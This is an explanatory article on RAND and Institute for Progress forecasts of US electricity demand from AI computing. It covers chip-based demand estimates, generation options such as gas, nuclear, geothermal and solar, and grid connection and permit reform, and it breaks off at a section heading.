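# RAND and Institute for Progress Analyses of US Power Needs for AI Computing

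## The reports and their forecasts of AI's power demand

RAND and the Institute for Progress (IFP) are American think tanks that published separate estimates, in 2024 and 2025, of how much electricity artificial intelligence would need by 2030. RAND is a large nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, with a long history of work for the US military. IFP is a smaller group in Washington that works on science, technology and infrastructure policy. They used different methods, but both argued that AI computing was growing exponentially while American power supply was growing slowly, and that companies that could not find electricity at home would put their data centers abroad.

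The Institute for Progress (IFP) began its three-part series, *Compute in America*, on June 10, 2024, before RAND's analyses appeared. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on the engineering of AI data centers. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two. The second, from late 2024, contains the power forecasts. The third, from 2025, is a policy plan best known for the "Special Compute Zone", an area with faster permits and power for very large sites.

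RAND's main report is *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim, which RAND announced in its newsletter of February 11, 2025. That March, all three joined two colleagues in a public comment to the US government, *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025), which set out priorities for federal energy policy. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 possible locations.

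Both groups measure AI's power demand in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power is the rate at which energy is used or produced. A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce. Its average output over a year is lower, and much lower for solar and wind. The demand comes from accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the computing for AI. Engineers link accelerators into a cluster, sometimes across several data centers, to work on one task. Training, which builds a model, is the most demanding such task. Inference, which runs the finished model for users, needs only small groups of chips at a time but a great many chips overall.

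### RAND's extrapolation from chip supply

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim estimated how much power AI data centers would need if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. RAND reported in its newsletter that AI data centers globally would need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 alone, more than Utah's total capacity. Altogether, the world's AI data centers would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. For comparison, RAND cited 88 GW for the world's data centers of all kinds in 2022, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, which reproduces RAND's key findings.

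The starting point is a total of about 21 GW in 2025, from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. This makes sense only as a global figure, though the report gives it directly after a sentence about growth in the United States. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, and the research group Epoch AI put American AI demand at just 5 GW that year, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

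In RAND's forecast, power demand multiplies by 1.8 each year from 2025 to 2027, rising from 21 GW to 68 GW. Growth then slows slightly to about 1.7 times a year, bringing demand to 327 GW in 2030. Because growth compounds, small changes in the rate make a large difference over five years. At 1.5 times a year, demand would reach about 160 GW in 2030, about half of RAND's figure.

RAND also forecast that a single training run could require 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, if the computation used for training kept to its trend. This forecast applies to any country, since the run would need the same power wherever it took place. The increase amounts to growth of 2.8 times a year, much faster than the forecast for the sector as a whole. Even so, 8 GW would be only about 2% of the 327 GW forecast for the sector. The difficulty would be delivering the output of eight reactors to one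 place. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim noted that developers might avoid this by learning to divide a training run among several locations.

### IFP's first route: from training runs to a 5 GW cluster

Fist and Datta, of the Institute for Progress, also forecast power demand separately for the largest cluster and the whole sector. For the cluster, they began with the computation used for the most demanding models, which had grown about fivefold a year. Part of this growth came from better chips, which provided about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year. Developers also spent two to three times more on hardware each year.

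A developer can train for longer or get more work out of each chip, so its cluster does not have to grow at the same fivefold rate. OpenAI did both between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster had only six times the peak speed. The training run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips worked at 33% of their theoretical maximum instead of 20%.

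Fist and Datta argue that these savings run out quickly:

- Perfect use of the chips, which nobody achieves in practice, would shrink the required cluster by a factor of 2.5.
- A run of about 14 months would shrink it by a further factor of 4.4 compared with GPT-4. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to wait and start later with improved chips and software.

Multiplying the two gives a factor of 11. Something that grows fivefold a year grows elevenfold in a year and a half, so developers could gain at most 18 months. After that, they would need bigger clusters. This part of the argument is sound as long as the fivefold trend continues, and its assumptions about what developers could save are generous.

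The step from there to 5 GW is less well supported. The largest clusters under construction in 2024 had about 100,000 accelerators, and Fist and Datta expected around a million by 2030. In their appendix, they assume 1,020 watts for each GPU and its share of the server, plus 30% for cooling and other building loads, so a million GPUs would draw about 1.3 GW. A 5 GW cluster would need nearly four million of them, or chips that each draw far more power.

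The 5 GW figure also matches a press report, cited by Fist and Datta, that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer of up to that size for as early as 2028. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly took about 30 MW to train, so reaching 5 GW by 2030 would mean growth of 2.1 times a year. That is close to the historical rate of 2.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for the power demand of the largest training runs. Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, and IFP's 5 GW and RAND's 8 GW are both in the lower half of that range.

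### IFP's second route: from chip shipments to global demand

Fist and Datta estimated the whole sector's power demand from the number of chips in use. They estimated that manufacturers shipped 4.8 million AI accelerators in 2023, including 3.85 million GPUs and 965,000 TPUs. They took a growth rate of 50% a year from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the great majority of these chips, and assumed that a quarter of the accelerators retire each year. They used an average power draw of 1,020 watts for a GPU and 277 watts for a TPU, then multiplied by 1.3 to account for power used by the building. The result was 130 GW of added demand worldwide between 2024 and 2030, on top of about 10 GW in 2024.

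Fist and Datta's chip count contains an error. They write that shipments growing 50% a year from 4.8 million in 2023 will reach around 40 million in 2030, but seven years of growth at that rate would give 82 million. Reaching 40 million would require growth of about 35% a year.

The 130 GW forecast does not use the wrong number. A year-by-year calculation from the appendix, with 50% growth and a quarter of all chips (including new ones) retired annually, leaves about 123 million accelerators in use in 2030. Their demand grows by 130 GW from a 2024 starting point of 9 GW, close to the stated 10 GW. With shipments of only 40 million in 2030, the same calculation gives 67 GW. Retiring no chips in their first year would raise the forecast to about 170 GW.

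The same inputs give 16 GW for IFP's path at the end of 2025, or 20 GW if every chip runs at full power. RAND's figure for that year is 21 GW. The two forecasts therefore start at nearly the same level, and most of the difference between their 2030 totals, about 140 GW for IFP and 327 GW for RAND, comes from their assumed growth rates.

Fist and Datta presented four other estimates alongside their own. One uses the same chip count but has building overhead falling from 30% to 5% by 2030. Another draws on SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracked more than 3,500 data centers in North America and combined that data with global data. A third applies the falling overhead to the SemiAnalysis estimate. The fourth and lowest is from the bank Goldman Sachs, which assumed steady gains in efficiency. Fist and Datta compared all five estimates with expected growth in US electricity generation. They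 put that growth at 30 GW by 2030, or 5 GW a year, versus an average of 50 GW a year in China since 2010.

The last two columns of the table follow from that rate of 5 GW a year.

| Estimate | Added global AI demand | Period | Demand as a percentage of US growth | Share of the demand that US growth could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 | 433% | 23% |
| Chip production, falling overhead | 105 GW | 2024–2030 | 350% | 29% |
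| SemiAnalysis | 90 GW | 2024–2028 | 450% | 22% |
| SemiAnalysis, falling overhead | 78 GW | 2024–2028 | 390% | 26% |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 GW | 2024–2030 | 67% | All of it |

Fist and Datta give the range as 60% to 330%, which does not match their headline comparison of 130 GW with 30 GW. The range would fit a top estimate of 105 GW and US growth of about 32 GW. The correct percentages are higher, so the mistake makes their case look weaker.

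### From global demand to an American shortage

A more serious problem is that the analysis compares worldwide demand with American supply. Whether the United States runs short depends on how much of the new computing companies want to place there. On the 130 GW estimate, a US share of 23% would use up all the expected growth in generation, and a share of one half would need 65 GW, more than twice that growth. For the four higher estimates, almost any realistic share produces a shortage. On the Goldman Sachs estimate, the United States would have enough power even if it hosted every new AI data center in the world, unless other users took more than a third of the new supply. Fist and Datta point out that electric vehicles and industry will need some of it, but their lowest estimate still does not support their conclusion that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad.

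Fist and Datta's figure of 30 GW for US growth is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2021*, which predates ChatGPT. Power plants generate roughly what customers use, so forecasters who expected little new demand in 2021 also expected little new generation. The figure therefore shows that nobody had planned for AI on this scale, but not how much the country could build once customers were willing to pay. Fist and Datta need their other evidence, on slow permits, transmission lines and grid connections, to establish that.

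Other researchers agreed that supplying the power would be difficult but did not accept that data centers would leave the country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites both RAND and IFP on the challenge of adding enough power generation in the United States, and notes that no known industrial facility yet needed several gigawatts. It still concludes that the United States will probably keep its lead.

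### The objection from chip supply

In July 2025 the energy consultancy London Economics (2025) argued that forecasts of US data center demand were too high because the world could not make enough chips to fill the buildings. It compared the growth that US grid operators were reporting with global chip production. CIO Dive reported its finding that manufacturing capacity for AI chips had grown 6.1% a year over the previous decade. Raising that rate to 10.7% would provide chips for 63 GW of new demand worldwide through 2030. The grid operators expected 57 GW in the United States alone, which would require more than 90% of the new chips, although the US share was just under 50%. London Economics concluded that developers were asking for more connections than they meant to use, and that new power plants, lines and pipelines might be underused.

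The point about connection requests is a good one, and Fist and Datta also write that speculative bids for power make it harder for utilities to plan. The ceiling on chips is much less convincing. Fist and Datta estimate that accelerators took up only about 3% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity in 2024, so manufacturers could multiply their output of AI chips by giving them more of the existing capacity, even if total capacity grew slowly. Sales have since grown far faster than 10.7% a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Power demand grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt, but the gap between 2.5-fold and 10.7% annual growth is very wide.

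London Economics tested the forecasts of American grid operators. RAND and IFP instead started from chip supply, so double-counted connection requests could not inflate their totals.

### Later forecasts

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI published a forecast of AI power demand in the United States alone, which the two think tanks had not done. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimated that this demand could rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. That is growth of about 1.6 times a year, between IFP's rate and RAND's. The added 45 GW is 1.5 times the 30 GW of new generation in IFP's comparison. This implies a shortage even without inferring American demand from a global forecast, if supply grows as slowly as the 2021 outlook implied.

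Government-funded researchers have since raised their forecasts. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect data centers of all kinds to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. This is an average of 74 GW over the year. Their range is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 9.5% to 15.3%. The 2024 edition gave a range of 6.7% to 12.0% for 2028. EPRI's 2026 estimate, cited in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), is similar at 9% to 17% by 2030.

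Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory based their estimate on expected equipment shipments and tested which assumptions affect it most. More AI chips than expected would add 15 terawatt-hours, while heavier use of AI servers and higher idle power would together add 133. How intensively companies run their chips may therefore matter more than a moderate error in the number of chips, but there is little public information about it.

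Forecasts for later years have changed even more. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reported in July that the research firm BloombergNEF had raised its forecast of US data center power demand in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW in seven months. The new figure is about 2.5 times the firm's April 2025 forecast. The International Energy Agency expects slower growth, with power demand from AI data centers doubling by 2030, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. On RAND's path, demand would nearly quintuple between 2027 and 2030.

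### AI capacity in operation

The early part of the forecasts can now be checked. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, compared with RAND's forecast of 21 GW. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI assumed that every chip runs at full power simultaneously and multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and the rest of the facility. Some of the chips may also have been waiting for a data center to house them. Still, the estimate gives no sign that RAND's starting point was too high.

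Satellite images and permit documents provide a second check. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers, most of them American, with a total capacity of 20.4 GW. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the count covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites use as much power for the same computing, the world's total capacity is around 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. RAND's growth rate gives about 38 GW for 2026, so its forecast is on course so far, but the range is too wide to distinguish RAND's rate from IFP's.

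Single sites have grown faster than RAND expected. RAND forecast that a single training run would need 1 GW in one location by 2028. Two sites already have more than 1 GW of computing equipment, not counting cooling: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW, and New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with 1,037 MW. However, companies can divide a site among many tasks and users, so a single training run may not use all of its power.

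The 8 GW site in RAND's forecast looks much further away. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes planned sites only once construction has started. The largest project it lists, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. To meet RAND's forecast, a company would have to build a site three and a half times as large within the following two years or so. Developers are instead adding capacity in several places. OpenAI's Stargate program, which Epoch AI expects to exceed 9 GW by 2029, is spread over seven American sites.

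## Gas, nuclear and geothermal power for data centers

IFP argues that AI data centers need firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock in any weather, because their chips cost far more than the electricity that runs them. When a chip sits idle, its owner saves a little on power but wastes much more capital.

IFP's example is a data center filled with H100s, Nvidia chips one generation behind the company's flagship at the time. Building one cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, a typical working life for such chips. IFP assumes that each chip averages 80% of its 700-watt maximum power, then multiplies by 1.25 for overheads, which again gives 700 watts. That is 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year, which at 9 cents each cost $552, about 5% of the annual capital cost.

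The electricity figure is too low because it leaves out the rest of the server. Adding the server and building loads from the Institute for Progress's own power forecast raises it to $1,045 a year, or 9% of the capital cost. The conclusion still holds, because a data center that ran for only a quarter of the day, when the sun was strong, would spread the same capital cost over a quarter of the computing.

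The need to run chips nearly all the time does not determine where their power should come from. IFP accepts that enough batteries could also provide a steady supply. It prefers generation at the data center's own site, or "behind the meter", because a new transmission line takes ten years on average, and a data center with its own power plant need not wait for one.

### Natural gas

Gas is IFP's main choice for the near term. In a combined-cycle plant, one turbine burns gas and another runs on steam made with the exhaust heat. Companies can build such a plant in as little as three years. The emissions conflict with many large technology companies' promises to decarbonize by 2030, but IFP expected speed to matter more. It hoped companies would later add carbon capture or switch to nuclear and geothermal power.

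The main obstacle is the supply of turbines. Early in 2025, IFP reported that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. Its evidence was thin, chiefly a post on X and interviews with two industry experts, but the claim has held up. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031 delivery. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts waiting times at four to seven years, depending on the turbine model. IFP wants the government to give data centers priority under the Defense Production Act, but priority alone would move them up the queue without adding turbines.

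Some companies avoid the queue by using smaller or rented turbines. Elon Musk's xAI started up a data center in Tennessee with about 14 modular turbines, according to the Institute for Progress. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to eventually exhaust the supply of rental turbines and spare grid capacity.

Other electrical equipment is also scarce. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites waits of two to five years for transformers in 2024, up from less than a year in 2020. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) identifies weak points in the supply of equipment for the grid and for on-site and temporary off-grid power. Data centers that generate power on site therefore avoid waiting for a transmission line but still have to wait for equipment.

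IFP also warns that gas plants could become stranded assets, losing their market before their owners recover the investment. It puts the payback period at close to 20 years, so the owner would replace the chips about four times before the plant had paid for itself. Each time, the owner could install new chips at the same site or move to one with cheaper power. Since the money spent on building the plant could not be recovered by staying, the owner would compare only the plant's fuel and running costs with the full cost of the alternative.

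The 20-year figure has weak support. A footnote in the same document gives 9 to 17 years and cites a study of a power-to-gas plant, which uses electricity to make gas. Even nine years is longer than two generations of chips, so there is still a mismatch. But a move away from a working plant is unlikely, because in IFP's own cost example, halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost of running a chip by only 2% to 4%. A fall in demand for AI computing would be a greater danger to investors, especially if the plant had no grid connection through which to sell its power.

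### Nuclear power

Operating reactors are the quickest nuclear option. Amazon bought a data center next to a nuclear plant, with a contract for up to 960 MW, or 40% of the plant's output. But such deals don't add to the country's power supply, so other customers must get their power elsewhere.

Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, but few are available to restart. Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a roughly 800 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, for 20 years at above-market prices. The Department of Energy (DOE) lent the plant's owner $1 billion for the restart in November 2025. DOE also funded a $1.52 billion loan for the Palisades reactor in Michigan, which closed in 2022. In mid-2026, DOE's *Powering America’s AI Future* still described Palisades as due to return in the future.

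New large reactors take much longer to build. The expansion of Plant Vogtle in Georgia took more than 14 years and finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget. The Institute for Progress estimated that even in the best case, a reactor begun in 2024 would not be ready until about 2030. DOE aims to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, so most of their power would arrive in the following decade. It also aims to get at least 5 GW from upgrades to existing reactors, which could supply power sooner.

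Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce 5 to 300 MW each. Manufacturers hope to save time and money by making them in factories, but have yet to show that they can. In 2024 only Russia and China had SMRs in operation, and their first projects had taken 11 and 9 years. Rolls-Royce was aiming for its first commercial plant in 2030. The Institute for Progress suggested that SMRs could start to supplement on-site gas within a few years, but its own evidence does not support that timeline.

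The United States also lacks much of the industry that new reactors need. Drawing on a DOE study, IFP reports that nuclear construction and manufacturing will require about 50,000 workers by 2030, while most of the current 100,000 nuclear workers operate existing plants. The country cannot make the largest forgings, and its suppliers could support only about 3 GW of new reactors a year even if all of them gained nuclear certification. At that rate, supplying the parts for one 5 GW cluster would take the whole industry 20 months. Many advanced designs also need more highly enriched uranium, which American companies do not yet produce commercially. Suppliers hesitate to expand without orders, which customers are reluctant to place until suppliers are ready.

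### Geothermal power

Conventional geothermal plants need permeable hot rock close to the surface. In an enhanced geothermal system, engineers drill deeper, fracture the rock with techniques from the oil and gas industry, and pump water through the cracks. IFP considers this the most promising new source because American drilling companies already have most of the equipment and skills.

To show that 5 GW by 2030 is possible, IFP counts the wells:

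- One well sends cold water down and two bring hot water up. Together, this "triplet" produces about 10 MW.
- A 5 GW cluster needs 500 triplets, or 1,500 wells.
- The oil and gas wells drilled in five American shale regions over the previous five years could have supported more than 130 GW of geothermal power. At three wells for every 10 MW, that is about 39,000 wells, so 5 GW would take only 4% as many.

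The calculation shows that a shortage of rigs and crews need not hold back geothermal power, but IFP assumes that the rock will yield enough heat and that investors will pay for the wells. The surface plants also need turbines, and IFP lists the type they use among the equipment that should receive priority orders.

Fervo Energy, the leading developer, has since moved from a 3.5 MW pilot plant in Nevada to a larger plant, Cape Station, in Utah. Blum (2026), in *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*, reported on September 24 that Cape Station had begun delivering electricity. Fervo says the first unit entered commercial operation six days later with a net output of 33 MW. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, notes that two more units of the same size should follow by January 2027. The Institute for Progress had expected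 70 MW in 2026, so the project is close to schedule.

A 5 GW cluster would still need about 150 such units. Barnard and Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* both treat cost as the main open question. Cape Station generated 726 megawatt-hours in September, equal to 22 hours at full output, far too little to show how long the wells will last.

### Coal plants and other existing sites

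IFP counted 74 American coal plants, with a combined capacity of 35 GW, that were due to retire by the end of 2029. Their average output would be lower, but still substantial compared with the 30 GW of growth IFP expected in US generation by 2030. Keeping them open would prevent a loss of supply but not add any, and they pollute heavily. IFP treats them as a partial stopgap and suggests building new data centers at retiring coal plants, which already have much of the infrastructure.

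In June 2026, DOE announced up to $500 million for 13 coal plants and new export infrastructure. The department's press release appears in Public Interest Organizations' *Exhibit to Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, part of a challenge to an emergency order concerning a power plant in Orlando, Florida.

RAND's later work emphasizes existing sites. In September, RAND (2025) called for better use of the existing grid. That December, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, identified the Rockport Plant, a coal-fired power station in Indiana, as the most feasible single site. They estimated it could provide the grid with 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, nearly enough for one of IFP's 5 GW clusters. They thought federal investment could also turn two medium-potential sites into strong ones: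 Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, and the Wansley Power Plant in the Southeast. In RAND's comparison of 22 sites, three of them retired plants, none had more than moderate potential.

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that better use of existing grid connections could add 65 to 130 GW by 2030, more than any other measure it examines. A new generator can take over the connection of a retired plant, or share one that an operating plant does not fully use. Developers would still need turbines, solar panels or batteries to use these connections. Backup and on-site generators could provide another 11 to 106 GW if they supported the grid in emergencies.

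### The cost of uncertainty

IFP argues that new energy technologies are slow to spread partly because of the "cost of uncertainty". Nobody can estimate how long a new type of plant will take to permit and build, so investors demand a higher return, which makes the power much more expensive. To repay $1 billion over 20 years, a plant must earn $94 million a year if investors want a 7% return, but $160 million if they want 15%.

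Developers usually need shareholders and lenders, as well as customers who agree in advance to buy the power. Technology companies had mostly offered only purchase agreements, under which they pay for electricity once the plant delivers it. The developer and its investors therefore bear the risk that construction runs late or over budget.

IFP's example is NuScale, the first company to win US approval for an SMR design. A group of Utah utilities agreed to buy 26% of the output of its first plant at $59 per megawatt-hour. After interest rates and the cost of materials rose, NuScale proposed to sell them 80% at $89. The utilities declined and the project collapsed, despite $1.4 billion in government funding.

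IFP lists these prices per kilowatt-hour, which must be a mistake, since $59 would be more than 600 times the 9 cents in its own cost example. The correct final price was 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly less than IFP assumes data centers already pay. The increase that ended the deal would have added only 2% to 3% to the yearly capital cost of an AI chip. A technology company could have absorbed it much more easily than a utility that must justify its costs to households.

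IFP wants technology companies to invest in power projects before construction as well as sign purchase agreements. Amazon had begun to do so, investing $500 million in the SMR developer X-energy and funding a feasibility study of a 320 MW project in the Pacific Northwest. IFP knew of no other large technology company that had made such an investment in a new energy technology. It wants the federal government to cover part of the remaining risk through loans and faster permits. More money would help developers through their first projects, but it could not quickly create the forges and trained workers that reactors need, so the nuclear part of the plan would not deliver power until the 2030s.

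### Data centers that use less power at peak times

Power companies build enough capacity for the hottest and coldest days, and much of it is idle the rest of the year. A data center that could reduce its power use on those days might be able to connect without new power plants.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the existing system could accommodate in this way. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions, which serve 95% of US peak demand, and added a constant new load, cutting it whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak. The table shows the results for three limits on how much electricity the new customers would give up. Its last column applies those limits to IFP's capital cost of $11,250 a year.

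| Electricity given up | New demand | Hours with cuts per year | Average length of a cut | Capital cost of lost computing, per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | $28 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | $56 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | $113 |

In nearly 90% of the hours with cuts, the new customers could keep at least half their power. These cuts would cost far less than leaving chips idle for a year while waiting for a power plant. IFP's cost example is therefore a good argument against relying on solar power alone, but not against brief cuts at peak times.

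CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presents the Duke result as evidence that about 100 GW of data centers could connect with no new plants or grid upgrades. Its author, Varun Sivaram, runs Emerald AI, which develops software for managing data centers' power use. Norris and colleagues claim less than this: they did not model transmission lines, and they warn that new data centers could overload parts of the local grid even if total demand stayed below its peak. That is a serious limitation if, as Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues, the United States has enough electricity and the problem is getting it to data centers.

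### Solar power, batteries and the value of speed

In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues compared the costs of four ways to power a data center, accounting for how long each takes to build. They modeled a data center with 100,000 H100s, needing up to about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The options were a grid connection, on-site gas turbines with diesel backup, and two designs for on-site solar panels with batteries. One solar design used alternating current (AC), like the grid, while the other used direct current (DC) and needed less conversion equipment because solar panels and batteries produce DC and chips run on it. The on-site systems had to meet the data center's full demand in at least 99% of hours.

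The DC design was 18% cheaper than the AC one on average, but grid power was usually cheaper than either. In West Texas, DC solar power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times the price in IFP's example.

Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of computing lost during construction. They assumed that solar would take two years, gas about four years including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state. They valued each lost chip-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. At that price, a one-year delay costs a data center of this size $2.1 billion. They also tested a three-year timeline for gas.

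| Cheapest option, counting delay | Share of locations if gas takes four years | Share of locations if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% | 56% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |
| On-site gas | Almost none | 35% |

These results support IFP's view that speed matters more than the price of electricity, but not its choice of gas as the main near-term source. IFP discusses solar power with batteries mostly as a future competitor to gas.

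Newkirk and colleagues' comparison assumes that developers can acquire land without delay, although a solar site of this size needs hundreds to thousands of acres, and a 5 GW cluster would be 38 times as large. Some of the DC safety equipment is not yet on the market. However, their grid prices leave out the cost of upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

The cost comparison between DC solar and the grid depends most on the value of lost computing. The full rental price is a fair measure of that loss for chips that a company already owns and cannot use elsewhere. A company that delays buying chips until the power is ready loses only the profit, which would be about $1 per chip-hour with IFP's chip and electricity costs. At the median location, DC solar and the grid cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61, so at $1 the grid would be cheaper in more than half the country.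 Solar could still be worth the extra cost for companies training leading models, which may value a chip-hour at more than the rental price.

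## Permits, grid connections and the federal role

A company that wants to power a large data center may have to wait for a utility, equipment makers and several levels of government. RAND and IFP describe all of these delays. Permits cause only some of them, and state and local governments issue many of those permits. IFP's plan, however, relies mainly on federal powers.

### Where projects wait

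RAND's early findings, reproduced by TweakTown, put the wait for a grid connection at four to seven years in key regions such as Virginia. CFR gives more than seven years for a data center of over 100 MW in Northern Virginia. The wait is mostly for the utility to study whether its system can carry the new load and then build whatever is missing, rather than for permits. IFP gives the example of developers who wanted to turn a closed tile factory in Oregon into a data center and had assumed that power would not be a problem. When they learned that the local power company needed an extensive study, they decided to generate their own power.

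The studies are slow, but they have a purpose. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia disconnected 60 data centers at once, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). This left the grid with 1,500 MW too much power, and its operators had to make emergency adjustments.

New power plants also need a grid connection, and they wait for approval in an interconnection queue. Permits become a bigger problem if a project also needs a new transmission line, because a line through several states needs approval from each one, often against local opposition. IFP reports that some lines take more than 20 years, twice the average, and that annual construction has fallen from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500.

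A data center with its own power plant can avoid waiting for a power line, but it still needs state and local permits. RAND found that developers had particular trouble with permits for backup generators and with environmental assessments.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions", which can include leasing federal land or lending federal money. A privately financed data center on private land usually needs no NEPA review unless it requires a federal permit, such as one to fill wetlands.

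The length of a NEPA review depends on its type. Government auditors cited by IFP found that environmental impact statements, the most thorough type, took an average of 4.6 years in 2012. A categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency has found to need no detailed study, typically took DOE one or two days. The 4.6-year figure predates the two-year limit that Congress set for impact statements in 2023, which agencies can extend.

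### RAND's estimates of what reform could add

RAND's advice in early 2025 was tentative. It called for more research into the bottlenecks and suggested that solutions might include simpler permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centers. In March 2025, Mahmood and colleagues responded to a government request for ideas for a national AI action plan, but they described their proposals in the title only as "possible options". RAND's later work quantified the problem.

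RAND estimates that the United States, on its current course, will gain a net 82 GW of capacity by 2030. Companies plan to add 300 GW, TechRepublic reports, but RAND's estimate allows for projects that companies never finish, plants that retire, and plants that cannot be relied on for their full capacity when the grid needs it.

| Type of capacity | Planned by 2030 | Net gain | Net gain as a share of plans |
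|---|---|---|---|
| On the grid | 151 GW | 33 GW | 22% |
| Behind the meter | 149 GW | 49 GW | 33% |
| Total | 300 GW | 82 GW | 27% |

About 60% of the net gain comes from generation at customers' own sites, which supports IFP's preference for it. But the estimate therefore depends on turbines and electrical equipment that are already scarce.

The 82 GW would have to serve all kinds of new demand and would be unevenly spread. Most of the planned grid capacity is in ERCOT, the main Texas grid, while some other regions could lose capacity as plants retire. Even Texas may run short. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports that the consulting firm ICF sees no spare capacity for demand growth after 2027 in ERCOT or PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia.

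The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, expects about 118 GW of extra grid capacity to be available at peak times by 2030, compared with RAND's 82 GW. It expects peak demand to grow by 103 to 197 GW, so the result could range from a surplus of 15 GW to a shortage of 79 GW. With RAND's supply figure, even the lowest demand growth would leave a shortage of 21 GW.

In September 2025, RAND estimated the effect of individual measures. If the share of queued projects that get built rose by one percentage point, the country would gain about 5 GW. A five-point rise would add 26 GW, bringing the net gain to about 58 GW. Delaying half of the planned retirements of gas and coal plants would add 22 GW, and adding batteries to every solar and wind farm could add up to 30 GW.

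RAND's June 2026 estimate is the broadest. RAND began with 66 barriers to new capacity, drawn from published research and discussions with experts. It kept the 17 that could plausibly be addressed by 2030 and in which the federal government could play a meaningful role. It sorted these into four groups, identified who would need to act in each, and estimated how much capacity the changes might provide. The last two columns of the table are derived from RAND's ranges.

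| Reform | Added capacity by 2030 | Share of the low total | Share of the high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | 16–54 GW | 17% | 18% |
| Faster and better-used grid connections | 65–130 GW | 71% | 44% |
| Better use of transmission lines | 0–7 GW | 0% | 2% |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11–106 GW | 12% | 36% |
| Total | 92–297 GW | 100% | 100% |

The totals are simple sums of the four ranges, but RAND warns that the barriers are connected. A faster permit achieves little if the plant then waits years in the queue. The result could therefore fall below the low total, and reaching the high total requires every reform to go well. Adding either total to the 82 GW baseline might also count some on-site generation twice.

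Grid connections account for about half or more of the possible gain, and permits for less than a fifth. IFP's plan concentrates on permits, finance and equipment. It offers less on the grid connection queue, which IFP expects many data centers to avoid by generating their own power.

### Special Compute Zones

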